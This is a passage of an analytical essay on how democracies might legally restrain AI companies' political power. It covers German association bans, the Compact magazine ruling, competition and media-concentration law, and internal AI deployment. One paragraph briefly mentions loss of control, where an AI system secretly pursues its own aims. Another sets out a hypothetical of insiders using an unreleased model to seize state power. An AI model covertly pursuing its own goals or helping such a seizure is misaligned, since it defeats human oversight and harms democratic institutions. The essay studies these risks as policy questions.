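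Under van Lit's definition, only some of these measures are militant. Removing anti-democratic speech qualifies because it limits a democratic freedom to protect democracy, but it restricts users rather than the company. The duty to assess risks applies to the company's own conduct, but it doesn't remove anyone's political rights and resembles the safety report a regulator might demand from a chemical plant. Giving prominence to trustworthy information is more delicate because someone has to decide which information is trustworthy, and an incumbent government would want to choose who decides.

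I-CONnect's *The State of Militant Democracy* lists the platform argument among examples of scholars extending the concept, alongside a suggestion that Taiwan apply it to Chinese disinformation. Netanel's version mainly concerns what people say through a company's product. An AI company could meet all these duties and still become the only supplier a government can use.

### Stopping dominance before abuse

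In *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (2026), Matthias Pfeffer, Jürgen Pfeffer and Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, want to limit the companies' power itself. They argue that an AI dictatorship would require only an alliance between very rich companies and very powerful states, not superintelligence. They put Europe's dependence on American digital technology at 80 percent. According to *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, a Tech Policy Press interview with Nemitz, they blame three decades of under-regulation in the book.

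Pfeffer and colleagues' main objection to competition law is that it acts too late. Authorities traditionally let a company grow as large as it can and step in only when it abuses its position. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, but they think it cannot break up the oligopolies that already exist. They want authorities to prevent dominant positions from arising, without having to prove abuse, and to enforce interoperability, so that customers can combine products from different suppliers.

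Pfeffer and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. Developers program the chips with Nvidia's software, CUDA, which works fully only on Nvidia hardware, so a company that has written its programs for CUDA has a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia chips. They regard this as an abuse and want the European Commission to act. They would also make platforms liable for the content they distribute, guarantee people a human decision where a machine would otherwise decide, and spend public money on decentralized alternatives such as Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers.

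According to the publisher's description of the book by Pfeffer and colleagues, a "robust democracy" must not leave the future to an alliance of Big Tech and the far right. Like militant democracy, their proposal is preventive, since they would act before a company misuses its power. But they justify their remedies mainly by the separation of powers, which they want to extend to markets. An authority would have to show that a company was becoming dominant, which is easier than proving that it wanted to abolish democracy, and nobody would lose the right to vote, speak or run for office.

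Existing law is a little stronger than Pfeffer and colleagues suggest. In 2009 Britain's Competition Commission ordered the airport operator BAA to sell three airports, including Gatwick and Stansted, without finding that BAA had broken competition law. Since 2023 Germany's competition authority has been able to break up a dominant company as a last resort, even if the company has done nothing illegal. But Pfeffer and colleagues are right about delay. They cite the European case against Microsoft as a precedent for action against Nvidia. A competitor complained about Microsoft in 1998, the Commission ruled in 2004, and the EU's courts upheld most of the decision in 2007, by which time a government could have won two elections.

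Preventing dominance also has a drawback that the book underestimates. The book says companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, while the German innovation agency it praises is to spend €1 billion over ten years. If European law kept companies small while American and Chinese ones grew, Europeans might depend on foreign AI even more than they do now. Interoperability has less of this drawback because it lets a company grow but makes it easier for customers to leave.

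### Banning a company under German law

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any law can control future AI. He argues that AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning that the categories of legal and illegal no longer apply to it. Courts can still decide whether companies broke the law by collecting copyrighted texts to train a model. But Veitch thinks these categories don't apply to the decisions an autonomous system then makes, because the system is not a legal person and no punishment can deter it. His most extreme example is an AI agent that runs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, and controls its own money.

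Veitch has a point about systems that no identifiable person operates. In most cases, though, the law can control a machine without treating it as a person by holding its owner responsible, as it does when a dog bites someone. AI companies have directors, offices and bank accounts, and Germany's association law shows how directly a state can act against a company.

The law defines associations broadly, whatever their legal form, and a special clause covers limited companies and stock corporations. A minister can ban an ordinary association if its aims or activities violate criminal law. To ban a company, the minister must show that it is directed against the constitutional order or international understanding, or that its aims or activities violate certain criminal laws, mainly those on state security and incitement to hatred. A banned company must dissolve, and the state can confiscate its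 assets.

If a foreign company has no organization in Germany, the ban covers only its activities there. In 2008 the interior ministry banned the activities of a Danish company behind Roj TV, a Kurdish satellite channel that the ministry linked to the PKK. The EU's Court of Justice later held that Germany could stop the company's activities in Germany but could not block the broadcasts from Denmark. A ban on an American AI company would face a similar problem, since its models would keep running on servers abroad.

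#### The Compact ruling

In July 2024 Nancy Faeser, the Social Democratic interior minister, banned the company that publishes *Compact*, a far-right magazine, along with a related film company. Her ministry argued that the publisher was directed against the constitutional order, and police searched its premises. The Federal Administrative Court provisionally let the magazine resume publication in August and lifted the ban on June 24, 2025.

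The Court accepted that a minister can use association law to ban a media company. But a ban is lawful only if the company aims to undermine human dignity, democracy or the rule of law, and pursues that aim in what German courts call a combative and aggressive way. Because a ban has to be proportionate, that aim must also shape the organization as a whole.

The judges found that some of *Compact*'s content attacked the constitution. They were particularly concerned about a plan for "remigration" that would treat citizens with foreign roots as less than equal. Much of the rest, including conspiracy theories and harsh criticism of migration policy, could count as protected opinion. They concluded that the unconstitutional content did not yet define the publisher.

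An AI company that wants to make money would fail this test at the first step. It may damage democracy by becoming too powerful, but that damage is a side effect, and the legal test is what the company is directed against. A minister could try to infer a hostile aim from what the company's leaders say. In Gultasli's interview, Huq notes that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has been very public about his philosophy of government. But a chief executive's opinions are not necessarily the company's program, and the minister would also have to show that they define the company. The Court would not ban a publisher whose whole business was political opinion, so it would be even less likely to ban a software company because of an executive's essays.

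Article 18 has the same limit because it also requires a hostile aim. Lowering the standard from aims to effects would allow action against AI companies, but also against large newspapers, banks and trade unions, which can all influence politics without wanting to abolish democracy. Even then, banning an AI company would be a clumsy remedy. It would immediately harm hospitals and businesses that used the company's systems, and the company's former customers might move to another dominant supplier.

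### Which law fits which kind of power

Some of militant democracy's tools therefore apply to companies, but they are designed for extremists who happen to run a business. AI companies are more likely to gain political power through their market position, by helping an incumbent, or through a few insiders who turn the company's systems against the state. Each of these calls for a different kind of law.

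#### Influence through market position

A company can influence politics without intending to. If most people ask one AI system about the news, a small change in how it summarizes the parties' policies could affect an election. Pfeffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found visits from Google to news sites had fallen by about 25 percent worldwide within a year, as AI summaries gave people less reason to click. This can weaken newspapers that investigate politicians, even if Google doesn't favor any party.

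Competition law suits this problem better than a ban because it applies to a company's market position instead of its beliefs. But it mainly addresses harm to customers and rivals, and a company can have great influence over public opinion without harming either. Some countries therefore have special rules for the media. German broadcasting law presumes that a company has a dominant influence over opinion if its television channels attract 30 percent of viewers, and such a company may not buy more channels.

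An attempt to stretch that rule shows how carefully a legislature would have to write a similar one for AI. In 2006 a media commission stopped the newspaper publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The channels had only about 22 percent of viewers, but the commission added Springer's newspapers and other media and arrived at the equivalent of 42 percent. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the commission had gone too far. The competition authority had also blocked the purchase, on ordinary market grounds, and the courts upheld its decision.

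A limit for AI systems would need its own measure of influence, since a question about a recipe matters less to democracy than one about pensions. Companies may deny that the concept of power over opinion applies to them. In November 2025 a YouTube manager argued that it was hard to speak of such power when the algorithm shows everyone something different. Pfeffer and colleagues reply that, under the Constitutional Court's case law, a company has this power if it controls the flow of information. Their argument is better, because personalized answers can still lean in one direction, and outsiders would find this harder to notice when nobody sees what everyone else is told.

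#### Helping an incumbent

If a company helps a government stay in power, the government has no reason to ban it. Huq told Gultasli that the best-studied public uses of AI are in criminal law, social control and national security, where it shifts power from private people to the state. The American government has also come to depend on a few companies, such as Amazon for computing and Palantir for prediction. He thinks this concentrates power in both the government and the companies.

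This situation calls for law that restrains the government. The German ruling on police data analysis, for example, restricted the police without judging Palantir. Such restrictions, like budget controls and audits, still work if the government changes suppliers. A company that knowingly breaks the law for a minister, for instance by hacking an opposition party, should also face prosecution, although that may have to wait for a new government.

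Secrecy makes these checks harder to use. Veitch cites Nemitz's argument that trade secrets and the confidentiality of investigations protect companies that supply surveillance technology, and that governments have their own reasons not to reveal how they use it. Disclosure rules therefore have to bind government agencies as well as the companies.

None of this helps people in another country. A European court cannot review a contract between the US government and an American AI company, even if Europeans rely on the same company. Pfeffer and colleagues complain that officials in Brussels and London now consider President Trump's possible reaction before they apply existing law to American firms. IACL-AIDC Blog's *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense* (2026) criticizes recent scholarship on democratic self-defense for largely ignoring threats from foreign states. It discusses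 propaganda, but the criticism also applies to dependence on a foreign government's favored supplier. The best protection is to have another supplier, which is a matter for industrial policy more than constitutional law.

#### Insiders who use a company's AI to seize power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which an AI system is available only within the company that developed it. It expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and says they may never release some of them. A company that automates its own research could improve its systems faster than its competitors and would have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

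If this led to very rapid progress, a few people might control capabilities that no government knew about. Stix and colleagues warn that such undetected power could cause "gradual or abrupt disruption of democratic institutions". They distinguish this from a loss of control, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

Suppose several executives used an unreleased model to break into ministers' accounts, blackmail legislators and disable police communications. Here intent matters, and criminal law is the natural response. Prosecutors can act early, since German law punishes even preparing high treason with up to ten years in prison. The company might also meet the conditions for a ban, because its activities would violate state security laws. But a ban would add little to arresting the executives, and it would punish employees who knew nothing about the plot.

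Criminal law has two weaknesses against AI companies. German law defines high treason as an attempt to change the constitutional order by force or the threat of force. Executives who relied on hacking and blackmail would commit other crimes, but their plan might not count as treason. More seriously, prosecutors cannot act against a plot they do not know about, and if it succeeds they may no longer be free to act.

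Stix and colleagues propose several ways to make such a plot harder. Companies would give employees different levels of access according to need, monitor how they use the strongest systems, and set up a board to supervise internal deployment. Before using a new system internally, they would tell selected government agencies what it can do. These proposals are sensible, but they are addressed to the companies, whose leaders could be the plotters. If the chief executive can replace the board, it is no more reliable as a check than a court that an incumbent government can pack.

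A legislature could make the safeguards compulsory. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Regulators may therefore need fewer new powers than it seems. In 2025, California passed a law that requires large AI developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use, but it defines those risks mainly by deaths and financial damage, so a bloodless seizure of political power might not qualify.

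Reporting to the government is risky because an incumbent who learns about a powerful secret system may want to use it. Opposition legislators should therefore receive the reports too.

### The danger to critics

The *Compact* case shows how quickly a minister can use these powers against the press. Faeser closed a magazine hostile to her government without first asking a court. It could not publish normally for about four weeks, and it waited almost a year for a final ruling. The judges protected it, but a future minister could use the same law against a left-wing publisher, perhaps before less independent judges. Incumbents in Cambodia and Turkey have used party bans against their opponents, and the American government's exclusion of Anthropic shows that an AI company can also become a target.

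Governments can abuse ordinary regulation too. In July 2025 the media company Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over a television interview with his election opponent. Three weeks later, the federal communications regulator approved Paramount's merger with another company. Paramount and the regulator denied a connection, but a company that needs a regulator's permission has a reason to avoid offending the president. A government can also use exemptions to help its friends. In 2018, the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets in Hungary combined them in one foundation, and Orbán's government spared the merger a review by the competition authority by declaring it to be of national strategic importance.

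Huq observes that militant measures have become more individual. Restricting individual extremists spares people who have done nothing wrong, but a government allowed to choose which AI company to restrict could single out companies that criticize it. General rules based on size are safer. The Digital Markets Act, for example, presumes that a platform is subject to its rules if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and its owner exceeds certain financial thresholds.

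Even a rule written in general terms can favor particular companies. Florida's 2021 law restricting social media companies from removing users exempted any company that owned a large theme park in the state, which protected Disney. In 2022, after Disney criticized another of the governor's laws, the legislature repealed the exemption. Courts should therefore be able to examine why a legislature chose to cover some companies and exempt others.

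Some remedies are also easier for an incumbent to abuse than others. An order to remove harmful political content requires someone to decide what is harmful, and that person may be a friend of the government, whereas an order that lets customers take their data to a competitor requires no such judgment. A break-up could ruin a company that criticizes the government, so the authority should need a court's approval before the order takes effect. In the EU, the Commission enforces the main rules on large platforms, which makes abuse harder because no single national government controls it.

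These precautions cannot make the powers entirely safe, but leaving the companies alone would not protect critics either. A government can put pressure on three dominant AI suppliers much more easily than on thirty. If customers can switch between many suppliers, a critic whom one company drops under pressure can go to another.
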